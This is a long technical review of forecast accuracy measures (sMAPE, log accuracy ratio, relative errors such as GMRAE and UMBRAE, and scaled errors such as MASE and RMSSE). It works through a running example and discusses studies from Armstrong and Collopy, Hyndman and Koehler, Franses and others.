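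Kolassa (2026), in *The Symmetric Mean Absolute Percentage Error*, concluded that the sMAPE is "either unnecessary or dangerous" and that nobody should use it. Its apparent advantage over the MAPE is that it is defined when the actual value is zero, but every positive forecast f then scores 200%, because the error is f and the divisor is f/2. A forecast of 0.01 for a day without sales gets the same maximum penalty as a forecast of 5000. A forecast of exactly zero gives 0/0, so the analyst needs a special rule for that case.

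If a slow-moving product sells on one day in ten, the sMAPE on the other nine depends only on whether the method predicted exactly zero. Hewamalage and colleagues note that the measure in effect requires methods to produce actual zeros. Kolassa adds that when a series has enough zeros, the forecast with the best expected sMAPE is zero throughout, which is typically useless for deciding how much to stock.

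Patrick Bower, a supply-chain director, had argued in the previous issue of Foresight that asymmetry hardly matters in companies. He called it a myth that people shade their forecasts to exploit an accuracy measure. About twenty years earlier, he had led a consulting team that studied demand in several businesses. All of them forecast too high, whichever measure they used, and Bower thought this was because the sales and marketing staff believed in their own plans. He suspected that few of them knew how the measure was calculated.

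This is reasonable evidence about sales staff, though it comes from only one consultant's experience. It is barely relevant to competitions, where entrants usually know the formula in advance and can tune their methods to it. It also doesn't apply to software that picks the method with the lowest MAPE.

### The logarithm of the ratio

Analysts who want equal ratios to count equally can use the log accuracy ratio, ln(f / y), which is the natural logarithm of the forecast divided by the actual value. It is zero for a perfect forecast, positive if the forecast is too high and negative if it is too low. It also equals the log of the forecast minus the log of the actual value, the approach that Stephen Taylor described in finance. The table compares it with the two percentage measures when the actual value is 100.

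| Forecast | Absolute percentage error | Contribution to sMAPE | 100 × log ratio, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | infinite |
| 10 | 90 | 163.6 | 230.3 |
| 50 | 50 | 66.7 | 69.3 |
| 90 | 10 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 110 | 10 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 200 | 100 | 66.7 | 69.3 |
| 1000 | 900 | 163.6 | 230.3 |

For small errors, the sMAPE and the log ratio are almost the same number. They part company on large errors, where the sMAPE flattens out below 200 and the log ratio keeps growing. A forecaster who likes the sMAPE for its treatment of ratios could therefore use the log ratio instead, unless the cap on very bad forecasts is part of the attraction. (It may be. Chen and colleagues count resistance to outliers among the sMAPE's advantages.)

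In the running example, the average absolute log ratio is 0.190 for P and 0.068 for Q. Reversing the logarithm turns these into factors that are fairly easy to explain. P's forecasts are typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.21, and Q's by a factor of 1.07.

Tofallis recommends the log ratio in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection* because it avoids the MAPE's bias toward methods that predict too low. He considers relative accuracy especially relevant when the scatter in the data grows with the values. Davydenko and Fildes go further and call logarithms the only correct way to average ratios.

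Like Taylor's approach, the log ratio fails on series with zeros or negative values. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* handled its 209 zeros by adding one to both the forecast and the actual value, which gives ln((1 + f) / (1 + y)). This does little harm when the data are numbers of students, which are always counted in the same unit. If one firm recorded its sales in items and another in crates, adding one would make the measure depend on units again.

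### Why people keep using percentages

Vanegas Arias, Lensu and Ruiz Palacios write in *A Symmetric Relative-Error Loss Function for Intermittent Multiscale Signal Modelling* that the MAPE, after four decades of criticism, is still the most widely used measure for comparing errors across different scales. They attribute this to its simplicity and interpretability. A manager who hears that sales forecasts miss by 12% on average needs no explanation, whereas a log ratio of 0.12 would take several minutes to explain.

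Some users have better reasons than convenience for measuring errors as percentages. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) notes that people in finance often measure gains and losses in relative terms, and that customers sometimes respond more to the relative change in a price than to the absolute one. The MAPE's worst failures don't arise when the quantity being forecast, such as sales or consumption, is well above zero. Hyndman himself prefers the MAPE to the sMAPE wherever the MAPE makes sense.

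The sMAPE is expressed as a percentage, but it is not the percentage by which the forecast missed the actual value. *Designing a double deep reinforcement learning selection tool for resilient demand prediction* chose it partly because percentages are easy to communicate to stakeholders. But an sMAPE of 40% can mean that the forecast was 50% too high or that it was 33% too low. In *best mape formula to use for forecasting* (2018), an adviser answering a question from a barbecue manufacturer objected to the divisor, arguing that a company wants to know the error relative to the actual value, not relative to the average of the forecast and the actual value. The adviser knew of no company that used the sMAPE and cited survey data showing that most used the MAPE.

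Even an ordinary percentage error, though easy to read, is hard to judge without a benchmark. Chen and colleagues cite a model of stock prices with an average error of only 1.3%. The price moved by about 1.2% on an average day, so a forecast of no change would have been slightly more accurate.

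## Dividing by a benchmark's error: relative measures and the 1992 comparison of error measures

Relative measures divide a method's error by the error of a benchmark. The stock model's average error is 1.3% and that of a no-change forecast is 1.2%, so the ratio is about 1.08, meaning the model's error is about 8% larger than the benchmark's. A ratio below 1 means that the method beat the benchmark.

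The best known of these measures is U2, which the economist Henri Theil set out in a 1966 book. It is the method's RMSE on a series divided by the naive forecast's RMSE over the same periods. In the running example, the history of L ends at 1000, so the naive forecast is 1000 for both periods. It misses by 20 and 40, for an RMSE of 31.6. P's RMSE on L is 10 and Q's is 30, which gives U2 values of 0.32 and 0.95. On S, the naive forecast of 10 misses by 2 and then by 0, for an RMSE of 1.41. U2 is 0.71 for Q and 2.83 for P, so P's RMSE on S is nearly three times that of repeating the last value.

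Armstrong and Collopy proposed a simpler ratio in 1992, the relative absolute error or RAE, which compares single forecasts. If the actual value is 115, the method's forecast is 120 and the naive forecast is 105, the RAE is 5/10, or 0.5. Percentage errors would give the same ratio, because both errors would be divided by the actual value, which cancels.

Besides removing the units, dividing by a benchmark's error makes some allowance for how hard the series was to forecast, which a percentage error does not. Suppose two products each sell 100 units this month, and a method misses both by 10. Last month one product sold 98 units and the other 60. The percentage error is 10% for both, but the naive forecast misses by 2 for the first product and by 40 for the second, so the RAEs are 5 and 0.25.

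The RAE adjusts for how much a series moved, which is not quite the same as how hard it was to predict. Christmas tree sales, for example, rise sharply every December. A naive forecast misses the whole rise, so any method that accounts for seasonality will get a tiny RAE unless the benchmark is the seasonal naive forecast.

### Averaging the ratios

An ordinary average of ratios can produce nonsense. If one method misses by 1 and then 2, and another misses by 2 and then 1, the ratios are 0.5 and 2 whichever method is the benchmark. Their average is 1.25, so each method appears to be 25% worse than the other. Armstrong and Collopy therefore multiplied the ratios and took a root. For n ratios r₁, r₂, … rₙ, the geometric mean relative absolute error is

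GMRAE = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n).

In the example it is the square root of 0.5 × 2, which is 1. They also used the median of the ratios, the MdRAE.

Another advantage of the geometric mean, Davydenko and Fildes note, is that the choice of benchmark doesn't affect the ranking of methods. Changing the benchmark multiplies every method's score by the same number.

Fildes, who had suggested a geometric mean after the first M-Competition, now recommended a ratio of geometric root mean squared errors. For a series with errors e₁, … eₙ and benchmark errors b₁, … bₙ, it is

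((e₁² × … × eₙ²) / (b₁² × … × bₙ²))^(1/2n).

The root undoes the squaring, so the geometric mean of these ratios over all the series equals the GMRAE, as Davydenko and Fildes (2013) point out in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*. On L, both formulas give P the square root of 0.5 × 0.25, or about 0.35.

Patrick Thompson of the University of Florida preferred the logarithm of the ratio of two MSEs, which he averaged over series. In the commentaries printed with Armstrong and Collopy's reply, he explained that these logarithms usually have a symmetric distribution across series, which makes an ordinary average reasonable. His measure is twice the logarithm of U2, so averaging it ranks methods in the same order as the geometric mean of U2. In the running example, the averages are −0.11 for P and −0.40 for Q, so Q ranks first.

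Percent Better, a cruder measure, is the percentage of forecasts on which the method came closer to the actual value than the naive forecast did. P beats the naive forecast in both periods on L and in neither on S, while Q beats it in one period on each. Both methods therefore score 50%, although their errors are very different.

Outside economics, hardly anyone used Theil's version. Only 2% of the 145 people in Carbone and Armstrong's survey named it. Armstrong and Collopy looked up 185 citations of Theil's books from 1981 to 1991 and found that academic economists had written at least two thirds of the citing works. They had devised the RAE for their own research before they came across U2, even though U2 was in Armstrong's 1985 book. They thought U2 was too hard to explain. Dennis Ahlburg, a specialist in population forecasting, disagreed, but they pointed out that he had written a paper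 about it.

Almost the only reason to prefer the RAE to U2 is that it is easier to explain. When Armstrong and Collopy summed the absolute errors over the whole horizon before dividing, the rankings correlated at more than 0.99 with those from U2.

### Six measures on 191 series

Researchers often have only a few series of the kind that interests them, so Armstrong and Collopy wanted to know which error measures are reliable when there are few series. They took 90 yearly and 101 quarterly series from the first M-Competition, along with the competition's forecasts. They divided the yearly series into five subsamples of 18 and the quarterly series into five of about 20, each with a similar mix of demographic, macroeconomic, industry and company data. They compared 11 forecasting methods on the yearly series and 13 on the quarterly ones.

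They ranked the methods on each of the five subsamples by each of six measures. A reliable measure should rank the methods similarly on every subsample. They checked this with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, near 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table gives the average correlation over the ten pairs of subsamples.

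| Measure | Average of the four | 1 year ahead | 6 years ahead | 1 quarter ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent Better | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| MdRAE | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| GMRAE | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| MAPE | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| MdAPE | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| RMSE | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.13 |

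Armstrong and Collopy concluded that the relative measures were the most reliable. This holds for the averages and the yearly data, but on the quarterly series the MAPE was far more reliable than the GMRAE, with a reliability of about 0.60 against 0.28. Extreme ratios may partly explain this. Between 3.5% and 4.1% of the quarterly RAEs were below 0.01 or above 10, compared with 2.1% to 2.4% of the yearly ones.

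They also estimated that matching Percent Better on 18 yearly series would require 18 series for the GMRAE, 19 for the MdRAE, 49 for the MAPE, 55 for the MdAPE and 170 for the RMSE.

These figures are less reliable than they look. Armstrong and Collopy derived them from a significance test for rank correlations, z = r√(N − 1), using the number of series as N. But N in that test is the number of items ranked, here 11 methods. The calculation also holds r fixed as N grows, although adding series should make the rankings more stable. The RMSE clearly did worst, but 170 is not a good estimate of how many series it needs. The comparison also uses only one-year-ahead forecasts, where the GMRAE did best.

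A measure can be reliable without measuring accuracy. One that ranked the methods alphabetically would score 1 for reliability. Armstrong and Collopy therefore tested whether the measures agreed with one another, reasoning that they should if they all measure accuracy. On one subsample of 18 yearly series, the average correlation between the rankings from two measures was only 0.34. The RMSE's rankings were almost unrelated to the GMRAE's (0.03) and tended to run in the opposite order to the MdRAE's (−0.31).

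On all 90 yearly series, the average rose to 0.68. The GMRAE's correlation with the RMSE rose from 0.03 to 0.79, and its correlation with the MdAPE from 0.40 to 0.97. Much of the disagreement on 18 series was therefore noise, and the choice of measure matters less with 90 series. The exception was still Percent Better, whose correlations with the other five measures were between 0.29 and 0.58, presumably because it ignores the size of the errors.

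Fildes and Ahlburg thought Armstrong and Collopy gave too much weight to agreement. Fildes argued in his response that agreement reveals more about the series than about the measures, and that anyone can construct examples in which two sound measures rank methods differently. The running example is one, but the rise from 0.34 to 0.68 is still useful evidence about economic series like those in the M-Competition.

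### What Armstrong and Collopy recommended

They recommended different measures for different tasks:

- To tune a model's settings over a set of series, use the GMRAE. An analyst who adjusts a setting needs a measure that responds to small changes. Medians often don't move, and Percent Better stops improving once a method has beaten the naive forecast. The RMSE and the MAPE do respond, but they rejected the RMSE as unreliable and the MAPE as biased toward low forecasts.
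- To choose between methods with only a few series, use the MdRAE, which is about as reliable as the GMRAE and less exposed to extreme ratios.
- To choose between methods with many series, use the MdAPE. Reliability matters less by then, and they considered percentages closer to the decisions that people make with forecasts.

As the last recommendation shows, they did not think relative measures were best for everything, and they called them "typically inappropriate for managerial decision making". Cutting an error from 40 to 20 halves the RAE, and so does cutting it from 10 to 5, though the first improvement may save a firm four times as much.

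For small samples, they also tried averaging the rankings from all six measures. They treated the MdAPE ranking on the full set of series as the truth and checked how well a subsample could reproduce it. The averaged ranking did better than the GMRAE on quarterly data, with a correlation of 0.56 against 0.41, but slightly worse on yearly data, 0.81 against 0.85.

Thompson doubted that these findings extended beyond the M-Competition, because its series were not a random sample from a larger population. Armstrong and Collopy replied that their conclusions about forecasting methods had held up on four other data sets. This supports their comparison of error measures only indirectly, since they had not repeated it on those data. They offered to help anyone who wanted to repeat it.

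### Fildes and the telephone circuits

Fildes published his own study in the same issue of the *International Journal of Forecasting*, using much more uniform data. The series record the number of telephone circuits of a particular type in service in localities of one American state. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz (2008), in *Exponential smoothing in the telecommunications data*, describe 263 monthly series with 71 observations each. About two thirds of the series decline steadily.

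Fildes too favoured relative measures. The logarithms of his geometric ratios appeared to be normally distributed across the series, so their average was a sensible summary. Thompson warned that, in his experience, this was not true of the M-Competition data. Fildes also found that the results depended on the forecast origin, and suspected that the M-Competition, which used only one origin per series, had the same problem.

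Robust Trend was the most accurate method on the telephone data. According to Madden and Coble-Neal (2005), it had been developed specifically for those series. It extends the last value by a typical monthly change, estimated from the median change so that a few odd months have little effect. Fildes, Hibon and colleagues (1998), in *Generalising about univariate forecasting methods*, then tried it on the 1001 M-Competition series, where simple exponential smoothing methods beat it. The preference for relative measures held for both collections.

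Even the size of Robust Trend's lead depended on details unrelated to the choice of measure. In the 1998 study, its MAPE over 18 months was 6.2%, against 9.7% for damped trend smoothing, in which the trend gradually flattens. Gardner and Diaz-Saiz cut the damped trend's figure to 6.8% by discarding irrelevant early data, searching more finely for the best settings and fitting the method by minimizing absolute instead of squared errors.

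### When the benchmark is exactly right

The RAE is undefined when the naive forecast has no error, as in the second period of S, where the actual value and the naive forecast are both 10.

| Series and period | Naive forecast's absolute error | RAE of P | RAE of Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, first | 20 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| L, second | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| S, first | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| S, second | 0 | infinite | infinite |

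One infinite ratio makes the GMRAE infinite, and one perfect forecast by the method makes it zero, however bad the other forecasts are. Armstrong and Collopy avoided both problems by replacing every ratio above 10 with 10 and every ratio below 0.01 with 0.01, a procedure known as Winsorizing. With these limits, the GMRAE over the four forecasts is 1.26 for P and 1.54 for Q, so P is more accurate by this measure.

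P wins because the cap gives both methods a ratio of 10 in that period, even though P missed by 4 and Q by only 1. If the benchmark had missed by 0.5 instead of 0, the ratios would have been 8 and 2, below the cap, and Q would have won with a GMRAE of 1.03 against 1.19 for P. Raising the cap from 10 to 1000 would still leave P ahead, since both infinite ratios would become 1000. P also wins if the period is left out, with 0.63 against 0.83 for Q.

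The cap also makes the ranking depend on the benchmark, so the geometric mean loses the property that made it attractive. If P's forecasts are the benchmark, no ratio reaches a cap and Q's GMRAE is 0.87, so Q ranks ahead of P.

The MdRAE needs no cap here. It is 1.25 for P and 1.125 for Q, so Q ranks ahead of P. Summing the errors on a series before dividing also avoids the infinite ratio. On S, the result is 8/2 = 4 for P and 2/2 = 1 for Q. This is the relative MAE of the series, although Armstrong and Collopy called it the cumulative RAE. It reduced the share of extreme ratios to 0.3% on yearly data and 0.7% on quarterly data. They saw little benefit in it, partly because cumulative rankings from the subsamples poorly predicted which methods would forecast best one period ahead. This objection is strange because the cumulative RAE measures accuracy over the whole horizon.

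How much this matters depends on the data. In Davydenko and Fildes's 6882 monthly sales forecasts, the software's forecast was exactly right only 47 times. But the naive forecast has zero error whenever two consecutive observations are equal. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* reports infinite or undefined relative measures for an ordinary series from the M3 competition for this reason. These ratios are useless on intermittent series, where the value stays at zero for weeks at a time.

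Percent Better is still defined on such series but becomes hard to interpret, because Armstrong and Collopy's formula counts a tie as a failure. If a product sells on one day in ten, and both the method and the benchmark correctly predict zero on the other nine, the method can't score above 10%.

Benchmark errors close to zero can be as much of a problem as exact zeros. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* notes that relative errors have an undefined mean and infinite variance, so a few huge ratios can dominate an ordinary average no matter how many forecasts there are. Chen and colleagues showed this on the 3003 series of M3, leaving out the periods in which the naive forecast was exactly right. The naive forecast came first by the ordinary average of the RAEs, with 1.00, while Theta, one of the competition's most successful methods, scored 2.06. Theta came first by the GMRAE,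 with 0.72, and the naive forecast came last.

### Many small errors and a few large ones

The GMRAE has a weakness even when no errors are zero, because a geometric mean can reward a method for some very small errors despite its large ones. Errors of 5 and 5 have the same MAE as errors of 1 and 9, but the geometric mean is 5 for the first pair and 3 for the second.

Davydenko and Fildes give a more general example in their 2013 article. Method A's errors follow a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, and method B's follow a normal distribution. Most of A's errors are small, but very large ones are more common than among B's. Both distributions have a variance of 3, so the methods are equally accurate in the long run by MSE. But in a million simulated pairs of errors, the GMRAE of A relative to B was about 0.69, as if A were 31% better. When B's variance is 2.5, B is better by RMSE,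 yet A still appears better by GMRAE, at 0.76.

A's advantage in the example is real, but the GMRAE exaggerates it. With equal variances, A's expected absolute error is about 20% below B's, so someone whose costs rise in proportion to the error should prefer A. A planner like Gardner, for whom large errors matter most, has no reason to prefer it.

Experts adjusted 4779 of the consumer-goods manufacturer's 6882 sales forecasts. Their changes raised the MAPE from 47.9% to 56.9% but lowered the MdAPE from 25.0% to 20.0%. With the software's original forecasts as the benchmark, the GMRAE was 0.86, so the experts seem to have reduced the typical error by about 14%. Their downward changes (GMRAE 0.70) helped much more than their upward ones (0.93).

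The 0.86 alone could result from frequent small improvements and occasional large losses of accuracy. Davydenko and Fildes checked this with an average of relative MAEs, which gives more weight to the large losses, and got 0.90. Most of the improvement remained, so the rise in the MAPE seems to result mainly from low sales in some months. A firm that had stopped the adjustments because of the MAPE would probably have made its forecasts worse.

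### Bounding each ratio

Chen and colleagues tried to keep the benefits of relative errors without the caps. They divided each absolute error by the sum of itself and the benchmark's absolute error, |e| / (|e| + |b|). The result lies between 0 and 1, and they set it to 0.5 when both errors are zero. If m is the average of these values, the unscaled mean bounded relative absolute error is

UMBRAE = m / (1 − m).

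The last step converts the average back into a ratio-like score, where 1 means the method matched the benchmark. On the M3 data, UMBRAE ranked the methods almost exactly as the GMRAE did, with a correlation of 0.995. Trimming the most extreme 3% of errors barely changed its values. In a test with ten invented observations, making one forecast drastically worse multiplied the RMSE by about 36 and the MAE by about 15 but had far less effect on UMBRAE. Chen and colleagues consider this a virtue because they assume one large error shouldn't significantly affect a method's overall score, but a planner like Gardner would disagree.

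UMBRAE also does not fully solve the zero problem. When the benchmark is exactly right, |b| is zero and any nonzero error gets the maximum value of 1. In the second period of S, P's error of 4 and Q's error of 1 count the same, as they did under Armstrong and Collopy's cap. The sMAPE has the same defect when the actual value is zero.

Over the four forecasts, with the naive forecast as the benchmark, UMBRAE is 1.22 for P and 1.44 for Q, so P ranks first. Chen and colleagues advise choosing a benchmark about as accurate as the methods under test, because the naive forecast may be too weak to separate them. But changing the benchmark can change the ranking. If P's forecasts are the benchmark, Q's UMBRAE is 0.90, so Q beats P.

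## Dividing by the past variability of the series: scaled errors and the case for MASE

A relative error divides a forecast's error by the benchmark's error for the same period, so one lucky benchmark forecast can distort it. A scaled error instead divides by the average size of the errors that naive forecasts made over the history of the series. There are usually many such forecasts, and they are rarely all exactly right, so the divisor is rarely zero.

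The best known measure of this kind is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, which Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler proposed in 2006. The analyst first applies the naive forecast to the past, predicting y₂ with y₁, y₃ with y₂ and so on. A history of n observations gives n − 1 errors, and their average size is the scale of the series:

d = (|y₂ − y₁| + |y₃ − y₂| + … + |yₙ − yₙ₋₁|) / (n − 1).

The scaled error is the forecast error e divided by d. The MASE is the average absolute scaled error over the horizon. Since d is the same in every period, the MASE of a series is its MAE divided by d.

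In the running example, every step in the history of L is 40 and every step in the history of S is 2.

| Series | Scale d | MAE of P | MAE of Q | MASE of P | MASE of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 40 | 10 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| S | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The average MASE is 1.125 for P and 0.625 for Q, so Q ranks first, though some forecasters object to averaging the values this way. A one-unit error on S counts 20 times as much as one on L, compared with 127.5 times under the MAPE in the first period.

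A change of units multiplies e and d by the same constant, so the MASE stays the same. Adding a constant to the series changes neither e nor d, so the measure can be used for temperatures in Celsius and for series that cross zero.

The weight of each series now depends on how much it varied in the past. Suppose the history of S had been 10, 17, 10, 17, 10. Its scale would be 7, the averages would be 0.41 for P and 0.45 for Q, and P would win with the same forecasts and outcomes. This is reasonable only if the series keeps moving by about 7, because a miss of 4 is less remarkable on a series that routinely moves that much.

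### Seasonal steps and squared errors

For data with a cycle of m periods, the seasonal naive forecast supplies the scale:

d = (|yₘ₊₁ − y₁| + … + |yₙ − yₙ₋ₘ|) / (n − m).

The choice of m can change MASE a great deal. Air temperature usually changes little from one hour to the next but may differ by several degrees from the same hour the day before, so scaling by one-hour changes gives a much higher MASE than scaling by 24-hour changes. *Hopformer* (2026), which presents a neural forecasting model, sets m to 24 for hourly data and 7 for daily data. Hewamalage and colleagues warn against comparing MASE values between datasets whose scales come from different benchmarks.

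The root mean squared scaled error, RMSSE, uses squares in both places:

RMSSE = √(average of e² over the horizon / average of (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² over the history).

In the running example, the RMSSE equals the MASE because within each series the errors are all the same size, and so are the past steps. The two measures differ when the history contains an unusual jump. If a series ran 10, 10, 10, 10, 18, its average absolute step would be 2, but the root of its average squared step would be 4. A method that then missed by 4 in every period would have a MASE of 2 and an RMSSE of 1. M5 used the RMSSE, and Hewamalage and colleagues prefer it for intermittent series, where absolute errors can favour a constant forecast of zero. They prefer the MASE when outliers are a nuisance that the forecaster does not need to predict.

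### Three ordinary series

Hyndman and Koehler made their case in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* with three real series: N0472 from the M3 competition; monthly log returns on Walt Disney stock, which include negative values and exact zeros; and monthly sales of a lubricant in large containers, which also include zeros. They forecast each series with four simple methods: the historical mean, the naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing, and Holt's method, which adds a trend. They then computed, for both the fitted data and held-back observations, the measures that earlier authors had recommended for comparisons across many series.

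Many of the results were infinite or undefined because of the zeros or, in the M3 series, consecutive equal values. The naive forecast's GMRAE should be 1, because the method is being compared with itself, but even this was sometimes undefined because the calculation required dividing zero by zero. Of the measures in their tables, only the MASE was usable on all three series.

They had left out rankings and Percent Better because neither indicates the size of the errors. Rankings also depend on how many methods take part.

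The relative MAE avoids most of these failures, but it needs several forecasts of the same series. M3 used a single forecast origin, so each method produced only one forecast for each month ahead. A relative MAE for the sixth month, for example, is just a ratio of two single errors and has all the earlier problems. A scaled error needs only one forecast, so Hyndman and Koehler could plot the MASE of four methods on the M3 data separately for each step ahead. A value of 2 in the plot means the errors at that horizon were, on average, about twice the size of the naive forecast's one-step errors in the historical data.

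Hyndman and Koehler called the MASE "the best available measure of forecast accuracy" and proposed that scaled errors become the standard. They recommended none of the measures used in the M and M3 competitions. Their three example series are strong evidence that those measures can break down on ordinary data, but they don't show that the MASE is better at identifying the more accurate method when all the measures work. That question is closer to what Armstrong and Collopy had tried to test in 1992.

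### Statistical support from Franses

A statistical argument for the MASE came from Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*. It concerns the Diebold-Mariano test, which economists use to judge whether one set of forecasts is more accurate than another or has merely been lucky. The analyst chooses a penalty for errors, such as the absolute error, and computes the difference between the two methods' penalties in each period. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its estimated standard deviation:

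DM = d̄ / σ̂.

If the methods are equally accurate, DM follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so a value above about 2 or below about -2 is unlikely to be due to chance. This result requires the penalties to have a finite mean and variance. Franses argued that squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors meet this condition. Percentage errors, symmetric percentage errors and errors relative to the naive forecast don't, because their divisors can come arbitrarily close to zero.

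Franses checked this by simulation, generating 2000 observations of a variable that depended equally on two others, plus a little noise. Two models each used only one of the two explanatory variables, so they were equally accurate by design. He estimated them on the first 1000 observations, forecast the remaining 1000 one step at a time, and computed DM with all six penalties. After 10,000 repetitions, the DM values for squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors followed the normal curve. The values for the other three were far from normal, and their distributions depended on the averages of the explanatory variables.

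The result is correct but supports the MASE less than it seems to. On a single series, scaling divides d̄ and σ̂ by the same number, so DM is exactly the same for absolute scaled errors as for plain absolute errors, and the MASE passes because the MAE does. The simulation also put percentage errors at a severe disadvantage, because in both versions the forecast variable had an average of zero and kept taking values close to it. Percentage errors on a product that never sells fewer than 50 units would have a finite variance. Franses considered one series at a time, whereas a competition averages over thousands of series with different scales, some of which may be tiny.

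### What a value of 1 means

*Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods* (2018) describes a forecast with a MASE below 1 as more accurate than the seasonal naive benchmark was, on average, over the history it was fitted to. A forecast can therefore have a MASE below 1 without beating the naive forecast over the periods being predicted. In the running example, Q and the naive forecast have the same MAEs over the two forecast periods, 30 on L and 1 on S. Q's MASEs are still 0.75 and 0.5, because the naive forecast's average error was larger over the history than over those two periods.

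At long horizons the gap usually goes the other way, because the scale d comes from forecasts one step ahead and most series are harder to predict further ahead. For example, no method can beat the naive forecast on average when the series is a random walk with normally distributed shocks. The naive forecast's typical error h steps ahead is √h times its typical error one step ahead, so its expected MASE over 18 months is about the average of √1, √2, …, √18, which is 2.9. Over six months it is 1.8. The best possible forecast therefore gets a poor score in both cases, and a worse one over the longer period.

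Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that MASE values from datasets with different horizons are not comparable. Hyndman and Koehler had already suggested fixing this by computing the scale from naive forecasts made as many steps ahead as the forecasts being tested. Hewamalage and colleagues note that this is harder to program and to interpret.

None of this affects how methods rank on a single series, but it does affect how much each series counts in a collection. Suppose one series is a random walk and another is pure noise around a constant level. The best forecast for the noisy series is that constant, which has a MASE of about 0.71 at any horizon because the naive forecast's errors combine the noise from two periods. Over 18 months, a 10% cut in error would lower the MASE by 0.29 on the random walk but by only 0.07 on the noisy series. An average of the two scores would therefore mostly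 reflect performance on the random walk.

Some recent benchmarks divide forecast errors twice. *This Time is Different* (2025), which tests forecasting models on data from monitoring computer systems, computes each model's MASE with a scale from the training data, then divides it by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the test data. It takes this procedure from GIFT-Eval, a widely used benchmark. *It's TIME* (2026), which compares 12 pretrained models on 50 datasets, does the same on the grounds that the datasets differ in how predictable they are.

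For a single series, the scale d then cancels, since

(MAE of the method / d) / (MAE of the benchmark / d) = MAE of the method / MAE of the benchmark.

This is the relative MAE, and a value of 1 does mean that the forecast was as accurate as the benchmark. If the MASEs of several series are averaged before the second division, d no longer cancels and still weights the series within the group. With L and S as one group and the ordinary naive forecast as the benchmark, P scores 1.125 / 0.625 = 1.8 and Q scores 1. The second division can still fail if the benchmark is almost perfect on the test data, but that is much less likely over a group of series than in one period.

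### Short, flat and very regular histories

A scale computed from few observations is uncertain. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, measured this while comparing TimesFM-3, a large pretrained network from Google, with classical forecasting methods. They generated 7200 series from nine known processes, 200 for each combination of process and length. The two seasonal processes had a 12-month cycle, so a history of 24 observations gave only 12 seasonal differences.

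For each combination they reported the scale's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation across the series divided by its average. On one seasonal process it was 0.33 with 24 observations and 0.09 with 200. With a coefficient of 0.33, two series from the same process could easily have scales of 0.67 and 1.33 times the average. The same error would then count twice as much on the first series as on the second, although their scales differ only by chance.

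More data did not help on the other seasonal process, which also had a trend. The coefficient stayed between 0.34 and 0.44 at every length. This may be because the trend drifts, so the typical change over a year differs from one series to the next however long the history is.

Ebrahim and colleagues consider the levels of the MASE imprecise in these cases but ratios between methods much safer, because both methods' errors are divided by the same scale on each series. With 24 observations of the trending process, for example, an automatic exponential smoothing procedure had an average MASE of 3.03, against 1.14 for the seasonal naive forecast. A noisy scale is unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but it could easily explain a small difference between the average MASEs of two collections of series.

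If the history is completely flat, the scale is zero and the MASE is undefined. A seasonal scale is also zero when the history repeats exactly from one season to the next. For example, the histories of L and S both alternate between two values, so setting m to 2 makes every seasonal difference zero. *Hopformer* leaves such cases undefined and does not add a small constant to the divisor. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) also records undefined scores separately instead of replacing them with numbers. Leaving the score undefined is better than inventing a value, but it means that a wildly inaccurate forecast for a product with perfectly steady sales is not penalized.

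An almost flat history causes more harm, because nothing marks the result as invalid. Suppose a shop sold 10 units of a product every week for 101 weeks, except for one week in the middle when it sold 11. Two of the 100 steps in this history have a size of 1 and the rest are zero, so d is 0.02. A forecast that is off by one unit then has a scaled error of 50.

The opposite effect could arise in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, which tests models on altered copies of each series as well as on the original. If an alteration made the history more volatile, a scale recalculated from that copy would be larger, and the MASE would fall without any improvement in the forecast. The benchmark therefore uses the original series' scale for every copy.

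Very regular seasonal series can produce odd results even without any zeros. In *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, Catt (2026) used only the training data to sort 47,992 monthly series from M4 into ten groups by how much information the present value gives about later ones. The median MASE fell from 0.741 in the least predictable group to 0.531 in the most predictable for an exponential smoothing method, and from 0.801 to 0.494 for the neural network N-BEATS. For the seasonal naive forecast, it rose from 0.839 to 1.235.

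The scaled errors, taken at face value, implied that the seasonal naive benchmark did worst on the series with the most structure to exploit. Catt attributes this to the divisor. Where the seasonal pattern was strong, the seasonal naive forecast had made small errors in the past, so the divisor was small and even modest new errors looked large. The ordinary naive forecast, whose errors have no such direct link to the divisor, did not show this reversal.

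### When the future is unlike the past

All scaled errors assume that the history is a fair guide to how much the series will move. Suppose a café's daily customers alternated between 100 and 101 for months, ending at 100, and then rose to 150 when a rival closed. The scale is 1, so a forecast of 130 would have a scaled error of 20. That looks very poor, but the naive forecast would have missed by 50, which gives the method a good relative error of 0.4.

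Hewamalage and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a seasonal series that changes abruptly at the forecast origin. The model's MASE is above 1, even though its error over the new period is smaller than that of the seasonal naive forecast. MASE still ranks the methods correctly within one series. But if the café series were one of 100 in a competition and a method scored 1 on all the others, the café series would contribute about a sixth of the method's total.

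A relative measure handles a sudden change of level better than a scaled error does, because the change also makes the benchmark's forecast worse. It is less reliable when the benchmark happens to be very accurate, as it can be in periods when nothing changes. An organiser choosing between the two has to consider whether sudden changes or unchanging periods are more common in the data.

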